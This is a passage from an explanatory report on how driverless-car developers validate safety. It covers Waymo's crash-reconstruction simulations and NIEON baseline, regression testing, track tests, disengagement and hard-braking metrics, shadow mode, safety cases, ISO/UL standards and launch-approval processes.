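*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) took a different approach and started from all 107 fatal crashes that occurred from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, which was part of Waymo's driverless service area. Waymo obtained records for 92 of the crashes, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 without knowing who would use the results or why. The researchers then removed cases in which Waymo's car could not represent the vehicle, such as a motorcycle or heavy lorry, and those on roads that had changed or had speed limits above 45 miles per hour, which left 72 crashes.

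In each simulation, Waymo's software replaced one of the drivers. It approached the scene as it normally would, at its own speed, and the researchers adjusted the timing so that it still met the other road user. The simulator modelled sensor noise and processing delays. In 52 simulations the software replaced the initiator, the person whose unexpected action had started the conflict, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39 it replaced the responder, the person who had to react. The software avoided 32 of those crashes (82%) and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit the car from behind, as in the original crash.

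Claims Journal (2021) reported that Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, said the study "helps validate" the company's belief that replacing human drivers can make roads safer. The results are encouraging but easy to overrate, because the researchers chose cases in which a human driver had crashed. Suppose two equally good drivers each crash in 1% of a type of encounter, independently of each other. If the second driver repeats only the encounters in which the first one crashed, she avoids 99% of the crashes, although she is no safer. The perfect result for initiators is even less surprising, since any driver who stops at red lights avoids causing the crashes that come from running them. The sample also can't include crashes that only a computer would cause.

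Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not a full estimate of safety. They ran each case once, so the study doesn't show whether the outcome would change if, for example, the other car had been going slightly faster than the police recorded.

### Comparison with an attentive human

A fairer comparison puts a competent human driver into the same conflicts. Waymo built a model of one, called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The model is never drunk, tired or distracted, so it reacts better than any real person does all the time. Its response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear:

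response time = a + b × (time from the first surprising sign to unmistakable danger).

Waymo fitted a and b to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. For each new case, a person marks the two moments, which involves some judgement. The model then simulates braking, with the full deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared reached in just under 0.3 seconds, and braking and swerving left or right. The best of the three outcomes counts as its result.

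*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, released by Waymo in 2022 and published by SAE International in 2026) applied the model to the Chandler crashes. In 20 of the 39 responder cases, Waymo's software had avoided any emergency by slowing early or keeping its distance, and in three the Waymo car was hit from behind. The comparison covers the other 16.

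| 16 conflicts that needed emergency action | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

The difference in prevented collisions comes from only two cases. If Waymo's software and NIEON were equally good, both cases would favor the software one time in four. The injury estimates are somewhat stronger evidence, because the software had the lower injury risk in all six cases where NIEON crashed, mainly because it reacted earlier. But in all six, another driver turned left across the car's path, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of conflict. In the seven conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming vehicles, both the software and NIEON avoided every collision.

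NIEON also starts each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen. This isolates the emergency reaction, but the comparison doesn't test whether an attentive person would have avoided the conflict altogether. In one case NIEON did worse than the original driver, who had been driving slightly slower than Waymo's software.

Waymo supplied the driving software, the simulator and the analysis for both studies, and the human model for the second. It used every available fatal crash, which limited its freedom to pick favorable cases, but outsiders can't rerun the simulations with different assumptions. Repeating the test on later software would be less informative, because Waymo compares crashes like these with its library of test scenarios and can add any that are missing, much as test data can leak into a training set.

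### Testing each software release

That library is the basis of Waymo's regression testing, which checks whether a new software version is worse at something the old one did well. Evidence from earlier miles can stop being valid after an update, and a simulator can repeat thousands of identical situations within weeks. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the set for San Francisco and Phoenix, which has more than 13,000 scenarios in which another road user does something surprising. Of these, 48% involve a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo (2022) uses this kind of test to evaluate new releases for its driverless fleet.

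Most of the scenarios use sensor data recorded on a test track, where staff act out a conflict at a safe distance. Engineers then change the positions or speeds in the recording to make the conflict more urgent. They simulate the sensor data entirely when a scene is too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as one with a tram. They avoid filling the set with scenarios in which NIEON would always or never crash, because those can't distinguish a good driver from a poor one.

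To pass, a release must do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious-injury events. It must do so in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, in all the vehicle scenarios combined, and in all the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. Waymo gives NIEON a faster response in the tests with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those tests stricter. The groups prevent good results with cars from hiding bad results with pedestrians, but good results can still hide a failure within the same group. Kusano and colleagues report that the software passed, but they don't give the number of collisions in each group.

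One release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in a group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing. Engineers found that the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. They judged the new behavior more cautious and accepted it, since the release still met the standard. They may well have been right, but their decision shows that even a fixed test with a numerical limit leaves room for the developer's judgment.

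When engineers ran the same software about ten times, random variation usually changed a group's collision score by no more than 1.5% of its scenarios. Adaptive stress testing would find more new failures than a fixed set of scenarios, but then two releases would face different tests. An extension in *Adaptive Stress Testing* partly solves this by searching for situations in which one version fails and the other doesn't.

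The fixed set also had gaps. Engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions from road tests in which a safety driver had taken over and another road user had started the conflict. The library had no matching scenario for 106 of them (25%), a large share given that it already drew on crash databases and years of road testing. Nearly half of the missing cases involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added the missing cases to the library.

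### Where simulation and reality differ

All of these results depend on the software behaving in the simulator as it would on the road. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* that it is not enough for a network to produce matching outputs on a real image and a synthetic copy. A steering network might choose the same angle for both images but rely on the lane markings in the real one and an odd pattern in the sky in the synthetic one. If the tester then adds fog that hides the markings but not the sky pattern, the simulated car may keep its lane where a real one would not.

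The researchers paired 96 real street images from KITTI with synthetic versions from each of ten image generators. They tested three networks, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, a program looked for a small change to the pixels that would shift the network's output by a set amount. The pixels it changed most show what the network relied on. The researchers averaged these changes over a coarse grid to make a map M, and measured the difference between the two maps as

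D = average over all cells of (M for the real image − M for the synthetic image)².

On 60 further pairs from scenes that the generators had not seen in training, the correlation between D and the similarity of the outputs was between −0.07 and −0.02 for the three networks, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The test therefore did not show that matching outputs are a good sign of matching evidence. In the main test, 426 of 2,880 comparisons (15%) showed relatively good agreement in appearance and output but relatively poor agreement in the evidence used.

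"Relatively" matters here because the researchers ranked the pairs against each other. In absolute terms, the outputs often disagreed too. With the standard generator, the drivable areas in the real and synthetic images had an average IoU of only 0.38, so simply comparing outputs would already have rejected many of these images. Three of the ten generators failed visibly, and training the generators to match the decisive evidence brought no significant improvement. The study also covers few scenes and no object detectors, and a second method for finding the decisive pixels ranked the generators differently for two of the three networks. The study is a good reason to check what a network relies on, but it can't show how large the problem is in a developer's best simulator.

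Simulated people can also be unrealistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares generated crashes with real ones. Real drivers brake increasingly hard as a collision approaches, but in scenarios from two earlier generators, LD-scene and Strive, the other car mostly kept accelerating towards the car under test. Developers who test a planner on those scenarios can make it better at surviving attacks, but they learn little about ordinary conflicts in which both sides brake. The paper's own generator, CrashSim, reproduces the braking and its timing more closely.

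### What makes a simulator credible

The evidence needed to trust a simulator depends on its use. To find faults, it only has to produce failures that engineers can confirm by other means. To compare two releases, it has to rank them correctly, so an error that affects both equally matters little. To estimate a crash rate, it needs realistic sensors and road users, and the right frequency for every dangerous situation. A 2024 draft listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024) proposes UN provisions for assessing the credibility of a manufacturer's virtual tests.

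The most direct evidence comes from running the same software through the same scenario in simulation and in the real world. Before each new driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 of its simulated scenarios on a test track, using soft dummies that the car can hit safely. Kusano and colleagues require at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. In most scenarios, they also require the simulated car to be level with or ahead of the real one, which means it has not slowed down sooner. These conditions guard against a simulator that makes the car look safer than it is. But a simulator could meet them and still fail to reproduce a collision from the track, if it produced a false one in another scenario. By the 3/r rule, even perfect agreement in 70 scenarios would be compatible with disagreement in up to about 4% of similar ones. The dummies also represent only pedestrians and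 cyclists, while just over half of the scenario library concerns other vehicles.

Developers can check a whole simulator by using it to predict a fleet's crash rate, then comparing the prediction with the actual rate. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes "simulated deployments" that produce these predictions, and says that neither simulation nor real driving is enough on its own. A large fleet can test predictions about minor collisions quickly because, unlike deaths, they happen often enough.

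## Test tracks and road trials with a safety driver

Testing on a track avoids some of the main doubts about simulation, because real light reaches the cameras and the tyres grip a real surface. Only the people and vehicles that the car might hit are artificial. But each run takes staff, equipment and time, so engineers can try far fewer situations than in a simulator and must choose them in advance. On public roads, the car also meets situations that the engineers did not plan. Developers first drive there with a safety driver, a trained person who can take control.

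### How a track test works

Engineers take scenarios from crash databases, which show how road users commonly collide, and from experts' lists of situations likely to cause trouble. They specify exact speeds, paths and starting positions for each scenario so that another laboratory can repeat it. Soft dummies and imitation cars on moving platforms stand in for other road users.

The simplest pass criterion is that the car has no collisions, but that is too strict when no driver could have stopped in time. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) combines rules for scoring each outcome with risk-based tests, which check whether the likelihood and severity of failures are within a tolerable level.

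Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, publishes a test procedure called the *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). It covers emergency braking in cars with human drivers, but one scenario closely resembles the pedestrian behind the van. A child dummy moves into the road at 5 kilometres per hour from behind two parked vehicles. The car approaches at one of six speeds from 10 to 60 kilometres per hour (6 to 37 miles per hour), by day or by night. The laboratory times the dummy so that, if the car didn't brake, it would hit the dummy at a point a quarter, half or three quarters of the way across the car's front. The speeds, light conditions and impact points make 36 combinations. The dummy's speed has to stay within 0.2 kilometres per hour of the set value, and the car has to stay within 5 centimetres of its set path.

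In the standard part of the test, a run at 60 kilometres per hour earns full marks if the car doesn't touch the dummy. An impact at up to 10 kilometres per hour earns three quarters of the marks, one at up to 20 earns half, one at up to 30 earns a quarter, and a faster one earns none.

The manufacturer predicts the result of every combination, and the laboratory runs only some of them. For the standard part of the test, Euro NCAP picks three at random by day and three by night, leaving out those where the manufacturer predicted no marks. A manufacturer that exaggerates risks losing the whole score for a scenario, but a small exaggeration can go unnoticed. If 2 of 12 predictions were wrong, three random runs would miss both 55% of the time.

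### Passing a known test

A developer who knows the test can buy the same dummy, record it thousands of times and add the recordings to the training set. This is a form of data leakage, and the network may then detect the dummy reliably but still miss a child in a raincoat. The developer can also easily tune the planner for a dummy that always emerges at walking pace. Every run of the child scenario contains a dummy, so a car that braked beside every parked van would get full marks, even though it would be unusable in traffic.

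Euro NCAP addresses this by varying the test. In its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), for instance, an adult dummy crosses at 8 kilometres per hour instead of 5. The laboratory can also change the dummy's heading or add street clutter. Euro NCAP requires no track test for the variations most relevant to a neural network, such as a pedestrian's appearance, rain, fog and low sun, and relies instead on the manufacturer's own field data. All the variations together account for only a tenth of the marks in the child scenario.

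A failure on a known test is more informative than a pass. If a car hits a dummy that its developer could practise on, it has a serious problem. Avoiding the dummy shows only that the car's sensors, software and brakes work together in a few conditions.

### From the first drive to public service

Waymo's planned expansion to San Diego is a recent example of the move from supervised trials to a driverless service. When SanDiegoVille (2025) reported the plan in November 2025, Waymo still needed state permits. In a new city, according to Waymo (2023), specialists first drive a small fleet by hand to collect data about the streets. The software then drives while the specialists watch, and engineers also run it in a virtual replica of the city. *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) adds that Waymo compares the car's performance with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities and refines the software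 where necessary.

On 8 July 2026, Waymo said that the specialists would soon leave the cars in San Diego and three other cities, with only employees as passengers at first (*From the road*, 2026). *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reported the final approval for San Diego in August. The first public riders followed in September (Waymo, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). The service opened to everyone on 14 October, eleven months after the announcement (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

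| Stage | Role of people in the car | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| First drives | A specialist drives | Streets, signs and local driving habits |
| Supervised trials | A specialist watches and can take over | Takeovers, and performance compared with other cities |
| Driverless trials | Employees ride as passengers | Whether the car can finish a trip or stop safely by itself |
| Public service | Customers ride as passengers | Crashes, blocked roads and problems with pick-ups |

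The largest step is removing the safety driver. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* says this step receives the closest scrutiny, because nobody remains in the car to correct a mistake. Before this step, the software is tested in simulated conflicts for the area where the car will drive. Kusano and colleagues explain that reviewers compare the results with other evidence and may change the scope or scale of driverless driving as a result.

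The driverless trial before public service is too short to measure safety by itself. If 50 cars each drove 150 miles a day for two months, they would cover 450,000 miles. Human drivers would have about 0.9 reported crashes over that distance, so even a trial with no crashes would be weak evidence of safety. The decision to open service has to rest mainly on evidence from other cities and on how closely the new city resembles them. Waymo's announcements in July and September include no mileage or takeover rate that the cars had to reach before opening to the public.

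When developers change the vehicle or road type, they return to an earlier stage for part of the process. In July 2026, Waymo was testing its software in a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with specialists on board, while its older cars carried the public elsewhere. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported on 4 August that the Dallas service was open to everyone before driverless freeway tests had begun there.

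### Disengagements

A disengagement occurs when automated driving ends and a person takes control. California has used a narrower definition, which covers takeovers because of a technical failure or a safety concern. From 2014, the state required companies with testing permits to report disengagements every year. Permit holders logged more than 9 million miles from December 2024 to November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026). They logged about 4.5 million miles the year before, 3.9 million of them with a safety driver, according to the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). These totals exclude simulation, private roads, other states and commercial service under a deployment permit.

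*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the best company's rate fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019, or one every 13,000 miles. American cars had an estimated 4.7 crashes per million miles in 2018, but the two rates are not comparable because very few disengagements prevent a crash. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* reports that when Waymo simulated what would have happened without each disengagement, more than 99.9% of cases involved no contact. That study counted every switch to manual driving, including many unrelated to safety.

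### Why miles per disengagement cannot rank companies

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, pointed out that the self-driving company Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and criticised the technology as unproven. The software may have become worse, but a change of route could produce the same figures.

Consider company A, whose car needs a takeover every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs and every 500 miles in a city centre. Company B's car is twice as good in both places. A does 90% of its testing in the suburbs and B does 90% in the city. Over 100,000 miles each, the expected results are:

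| | Suburban takeovers | City takeovers | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 9 | 20 | 3,450 |
| Company B | 0.5 | 90 | 1,100 |

A appears three times as good as B, although B's car is better on every street. If Nuro's car performed like A's, raising the share of city driving from 20% to 76% could explain Nuro's entire decline.

The takeover rate also depends on the purpose of the testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that testing a new component will probably produce a different rate from testing a finished system. A company that sends cars out to look for difficult situations will have more takeovers and learn more from them.

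The reporting rules also left companies room for judgment. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that California set no standard categories for the causes of disengagements. People can disagree about whether a takeover was for safety, and a company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt reports more disengagements even though its trial is safer. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the reports can record testing accurately without measuring relative safety. The DMV also said they were not designed for comparing companies.

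New California rules replaced disengagement reports in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies testing with safety drivers now report hard braking, system failures and miles driven every month. Companies testing without safety drivers report immobilised cars instead of system failures. The DMV's February proposal defined hard braking as deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second that slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more.

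Sensors can measure this, so the definition leaves less to judgment. But busy streets still cause more braking than empty ones, and a car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't brake at all. The definition also leaves out streets with a 30-mile-per-hour limit, where a pedestrian might well step out from behind a van.

### Shadow mode

A developer can test new software on public roads in shadow mode, where the software receives live sensor data and plans a path while a person or an older version controls the car. Engineers look for disagreements between the new software's plan and what the car did. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian and the new software would have braked half a second later, the car can save the recording for review. Shadow mode costs little and exposes no one to the new software's mistakes.

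Like log replay, shadow mode doesn't show what would have happened after the first disagreement if the car had followed the new software's choice. Agreement doesn't prove that the software is safe, since it and the driver may both have overlooked the same cyclist. Most disagreements are harmless, such as a slightly earlier lane change.

Sorting them is a large task for a big fleet. Cars using Tesla's Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), covered about 29 million miles a day in late April 2026, according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026). If a shadow version disagreed with the active one once every 1,000 miles, it would produce about 29,000 cases a day, and the developer would need software to choose which ones a person sees.

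### What supervised miles can show about driverless ones

The same article reports that Tesla's supervised fleet passed 10 billion miles in May 2026. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said the company needed about that much driving data for safe unsupervised driving. Such miles are useful for finding faults, because no test fleet encounters as many odd situations and each takeover can point engineers to a mistake. But if real traffic is like the traffic Koopman's second car faces, with 100,000 kinds of surprise that each occur once in 100 billion miles, 10 billion miles would include only about 10% of them.

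Takeovers can also help estimate how the software would have done alone. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators. It reports 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and another 29 that simulation predicted would have happened if the operators had not taken over. Five of the eight most serious events, those with an actual or expected airbag deployment, occurred only in simulation, so a count of real collisions alone would have missed them. The researchers simulated the software version that had been in the car, because later versions already reflected what engineers had learned from these takeovers.

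Without such an analysis, a supervised crash rate reveals little about the software. For crashes that software errors cause, a simple model is

supervised crash rate = f × m,

where f is the rate of errors that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in, and m is the share that the driver fails to correct. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million supervised miles, against one per 660,000 for the average American driver. Sina Auto notes that experts dispute how Tesla counts crashes. Even if the figure is right, and software errors cause all the crashes, it fits very different systems:

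| Errors that drivers correct | Miles between crashes without a driver |
|---|---|
| 99% | 53,000 |
| 90% | 530,000 |
| 50% | 2.65 million |

By Tesla's benchmark, the system in the top row would crash about 12 times as often as a human driver, and the one in the bottom row a quarter as often. To tell them apart, Tesla would have to show how often its customers prevent crashes. This is harder to show for customers than for trained operators, because customers also take over when they are impatient or want a different route.

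Customers' attention also varies. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) argues that the drivers who most need such a system may be the least able to supervise it. Tesla's fine print requires even the 93-year-old in its advertisement to pay attention. As software improves, drivers see fewer mistakes and may watch less closely, so the share of mistakes they miss (m) can rise while the rate of mistakes (f) falls. Professional safety drivers can lose attention too, as one did before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

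The mix of roads matters here, as it does for disengagements. City driving rose from 36% of supervised miles in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026, according to Tesla reports cited in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of the company. The post also counts 414 airbag crashes away from highways in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% from a year earlier. Part of that increase must come from growth in mileage, so the count alone doesn't show that the software got worse.

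A driverless car has to detect when it can't handle a situation, stop somewhere safe and request remote assistance. Supervised driving rarely tests these abilities because the driver usually takes over first. Only driverless miles test them fully, and Tesla has few of those. In July 2026 the company reported more than 380,000 with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the 3/r rule, even 380,000 miles without a crash of any kind would rule out only crash rates above about four times the reported human rate.

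## How developers assemble the evidence into a safety case

No single test described so far can establish that a driverless car is safe, so developers combine their evidence in a safety case. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries used safety cases long before carmakers did. Developers divide a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on public roads", into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test, a calculation or a review to support it.

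### One claim about pedestrians at night

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Each claim leads down to smaller claims and finally to evidence. Boxes at the side state the context, the assumptions and the reasons the smaller claims add up to the larger one. A symbol marks any claim that still lacks support.

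Suppose the claim is "the car detects pedestrians at night well enough for its ODD", and the ODD consists of lit city streets with speed limits up to 30 miles per hour, in dry weather or rain but not fog. "Well enough" needs a number. At 30 miles per hour, the 19.5 metres that the car needs to stop on a dry road become 29 metres on a wet one, where it might brake at only 4 metres per second squared. Engineers might therefore require the car to detect every pedestrian who is visible at 30 metres by the time it reaches that distance. The argument could then look like this:

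| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at 30 metres leaves time to stop | Calculation, braking tests on a wet track | Assumes that the car keeps to 30 miles per hour and the road isn't icy |
| The camera network detects visible pedestrians by then | 3,000 labelled night encounters without a miss | The true miss rate could still be 1 in 1,000 |
| The recordings resemble nights in the ODD | Counts of children, dark clothing, rain and street types | Engineers can count only what they thought of |
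| If the camera network misses someone, lidar finds her | Recordings from both sensors, night runs with dummies | Both may fail in the same situations |
| The car slows or stops if fog comes down | Simulated fog, blocked sensors on a track | Artificial fog may differ from real fog |

Suppose a pedestrian enters the car's path once every 1,000 miles at night. If the camera network misses 1 in 1,000 of them, it will miss one every million miles. If lidar detects 99% of the pedestrians the camera misses, the car as a whole will miss one every 100 million miles, but if lidar detects only 90%, the car will miss one every 10 million. The camera missed no one in the 3,000 encounters, so developers can't use them to estimate how often lidar detects a pedestrian the camera has missed.

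The claim about the recordings is the weakest, and the measured miss rate depends on it. If 1% of real pedestrians are of kinds absent from the recordings, and the network misses half of those, its miss rate is at least 5 in 1,000, five times the supposed limit. Developers can fill only the gaps they know about. For example, Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that the company, which develops driverless lorries, uses a test track to stage pedestrians lying on the road at various angles, because its lorries so rarely meet them in traffic.

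### What the standards require

Five standards cover different parts of such an argument. Each leads to a different question about a pedestrian whom the car failed to detect.

| Standard | Current edition | Question about the missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Did a component or program malfunction? |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | In what conditions does a system without a fault miss her? |
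| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | Were the network's requirements, data and tests adequate? |
| UL 4600 | Third, March 2023 | Is the argument for the whole vehicle and its operation sound? |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, April 2025 | What risk did the developer accept, and how did it validate the system? |

The draft of the next edition of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems. It therefore doesn't cover cases where a camera and computer work as designed but don't detect a pedestrian. A 12-week vote on the draft began on 14 October 2026, and UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gave 2027 as the likely year of publication.

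ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D, with D the most dangerous. Below A is QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, warn against treating QM parts as harmless. In their example, a Level 2 system lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable roads, and its perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable. The hazard rates only QM because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same error needs further assessment because it could cause severe injuries without any fault in the system.

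ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or training isn't good enough. Engineers classify scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe, then try to shrink both unsafe groups. Aurora classes icy roads as known and unsafe, and keeps its lorries off them. A lorry carrying windmill blades would be unknown and unsafe for a developer who had never considered such a load. The standard requires acceptance criteria and test targets but leaves the developer to choose and justify them. It also can't show how many unknown scenarios remain.

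*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adds requirements for AI. It covers the assurance argument, the data, testing, and the approval of a network after retraining. However, ISO says the document does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, which most perception systems use. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, 14 months after publication.

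UL 4600 covers the whole safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision, including human contributions such as maintenance. Its third edition added lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard does not set a crash rate or detection rate that every vehicle must achieve.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems from design to operation. It requires developers to define what risk they will accept, but the methods it gives for doing so are only "example solutions". It exempts systems that were already in development when it was published, and ISO marked it for revision in December 2025.

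A developer could follow all five standards and still have a weak case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that developers can no longer justify a release just by collecting the documents that standards require. They also have to show why those documents together support the safety claim.

### AMLAS and the learned component

Researchers at the University of York developed a method for making this argument about a neural network. They call it Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It has six stages, each with a template for part of the safety case:

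1. Define the network's role in the car and the safety requirements that apply to it.
2. Translate these into requirements that engineers can measure on a network.
3. Specify and check the data.
4. Justify how engineers trained the network and chose the final version.
5. Verify the network on data not used in its development.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements once installed in the car.

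Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a stop-sign detector. In the first stage, they require it to detect a sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. The chance of a false detection in each frame must be below 1%, and the estimated position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one. These limits depend on the rest of the car. At ten frames per second, a false-detection rate of just under 1% would produce a phantom sign about every ten seconds, so the planner would have to wait for consistent detections in several frames before braking.

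In the second stage, they replace the three requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which is convenient but can lose information. A detector that finds 90% of signs and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes, although it falls short of the original 95% requirement. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the developer to demonstrate that a detector that reaches the chosen score also meets the original requirements. This is one of the most useful steps in AMLAS, because an ordinary test report would show only that the detector passed.

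The detector must also reach 0.90 as conditions vary. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations, and few developers will have many recordings of a badly damaged, half-hidden sign in fog at dusk.

The developer has to argue that the data is relevant to the place where the car will drive, complete enough to cover the conditions there, accurately labelled, and balanced, with enough examples of rare but important cases. If verification shows that the network fails in the dark, the developer returns to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more night recordings.

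Specifying what a network should do is still difficult with AMLAS. The first AMLAS template assumes that engineers have already identified the right safety requirements for the whole car. AMLAS also suits a detector with a defined output much better than an end-to-end system. Its developers designed it mainly for networks trained on labelled examples, not for generative models.

### Which risk is acceptable

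A safety case also needs a criterion for "acceptably safe". Industry standards commonly use absence of unreasonable risk, which leaves room for judgment about what is reasonable. Another criterion, positive risk balance, requires the system to cause less harm overall than human drivers would. Developers can also set a separate limit for each hazard, such as a maximum rate of collisions with pedestrians at night.

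A car can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Suppose that 70 of the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles of human driving are to people in vehicles and 7 are to pedestrians and cyclists. A driverless car that injures 25 people in vehicles and 10 pedestrians and cyclists over the same distance has a positive risk balance, with 35 injuries instead of 77. But it fails a limit that allows no more injuries to pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers cause.

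A car can also meet the limit for every hazard and still injure people at a higher rate than human drivers do. Suppose a developer identifies 100 hazards and allows each to cause one injury per 100 million miles. A car that causes 0.9 injuries from each hazard over that distance meets every limit, but its total of 90 is worse than the human figure. Developers therefore have to derive the single-hazard limits from an overall limit. The single-hazard limits are also hard to confirm by driving. By the 3/r rule, confirming a limit of one injury per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without such an injury.

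Absence of unreasonable risk can be stricter than either. If 4 of the first car's 10 injuries to pedestrians and cyclists came from a known fault that engineers could repair in a week, releasing the car without the repair would be hard to defend, however good the total. The ALARP principle makes this explicit by requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Abbaspour and colleagues list ALARP among the principles developers can use under ISO 21448, along with GAMAB (a French abbreviation), which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces.

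A developer should limit both the overall risk from the car and the risk to each group of people most exposed to it. Without the separate limits, a car could meet the overall limit while transferring risk to those groups, as Koopman and Widen warn. The overall limit is still needed because the risks allowed for each group may add up to too much total risk.

### How Waymo and Aurora approve a launch

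Waymo (2025) acknowledges that companies have no common method for deciding when a system is ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria that Waymo uses. Several concern driving, such as how the system compares with NIEON, a model of an attentive driver, the predicted crash rate, compliance with traffic rules, and behavior near pedestrians and cyclists. Another covers cars that stop in the wrong place or get stranded. Others concern the company's work, including whether engineers have finished the hazard analyses and dealt with known bugs.

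Three levels of staff take part in the decision:

- Each criterion has an owner, who reports on how the new release performed.
- A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation.
- The Safety Board makes the final decision. It also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to relax them after a disappointing result.

The board weighs all twelve criteria together, and none automatically blocks a launch. But Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked an entire deployment and restricted one already under way. The board can also approve a release with conditions, such as excluding dense fog, starting with part of the fleet, or limiting the number of miles in a city. A mileage limit reduces the harm a bad release can do before anyone notices, but it doesn't make any single mile safer.

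Waymo has not published numerical targets for the twelve criteria as a set. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use, and that nobody can yet combine all the risks of such a complex system into one number. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, calculates such a number. Its vehicle has no controls for a human driver, so Zoox couldn't collect supervised miles in it as Waymo did. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports that the company instead combines simulation, track tests and road driving into a figure for total risk that covers both the vehicle and the people who support the fleet.

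One advantage of a single figure is that later crashes can show it was wrong. But it also combines well-measured risks with guesses, so it can look more precise than it is. Waymo's approach avoids this problem but makes the decision harder to predict or check from outside, because someone who knew all twelve results still couldn't work out whether the board should have approved the release.

Aurora's process relies more directly on the safety case. One of its cases, for driverless lorries that customers own and run, has about 550 claims, and Aurora assigns each one to a team that must produce the evidence. Its Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, gives the final sign-off and can demand more work first. Aurora allows no driverless launch until the case is "closed". In October 2024, before launching its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston, Aurora put its readiness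 measure at 97%.

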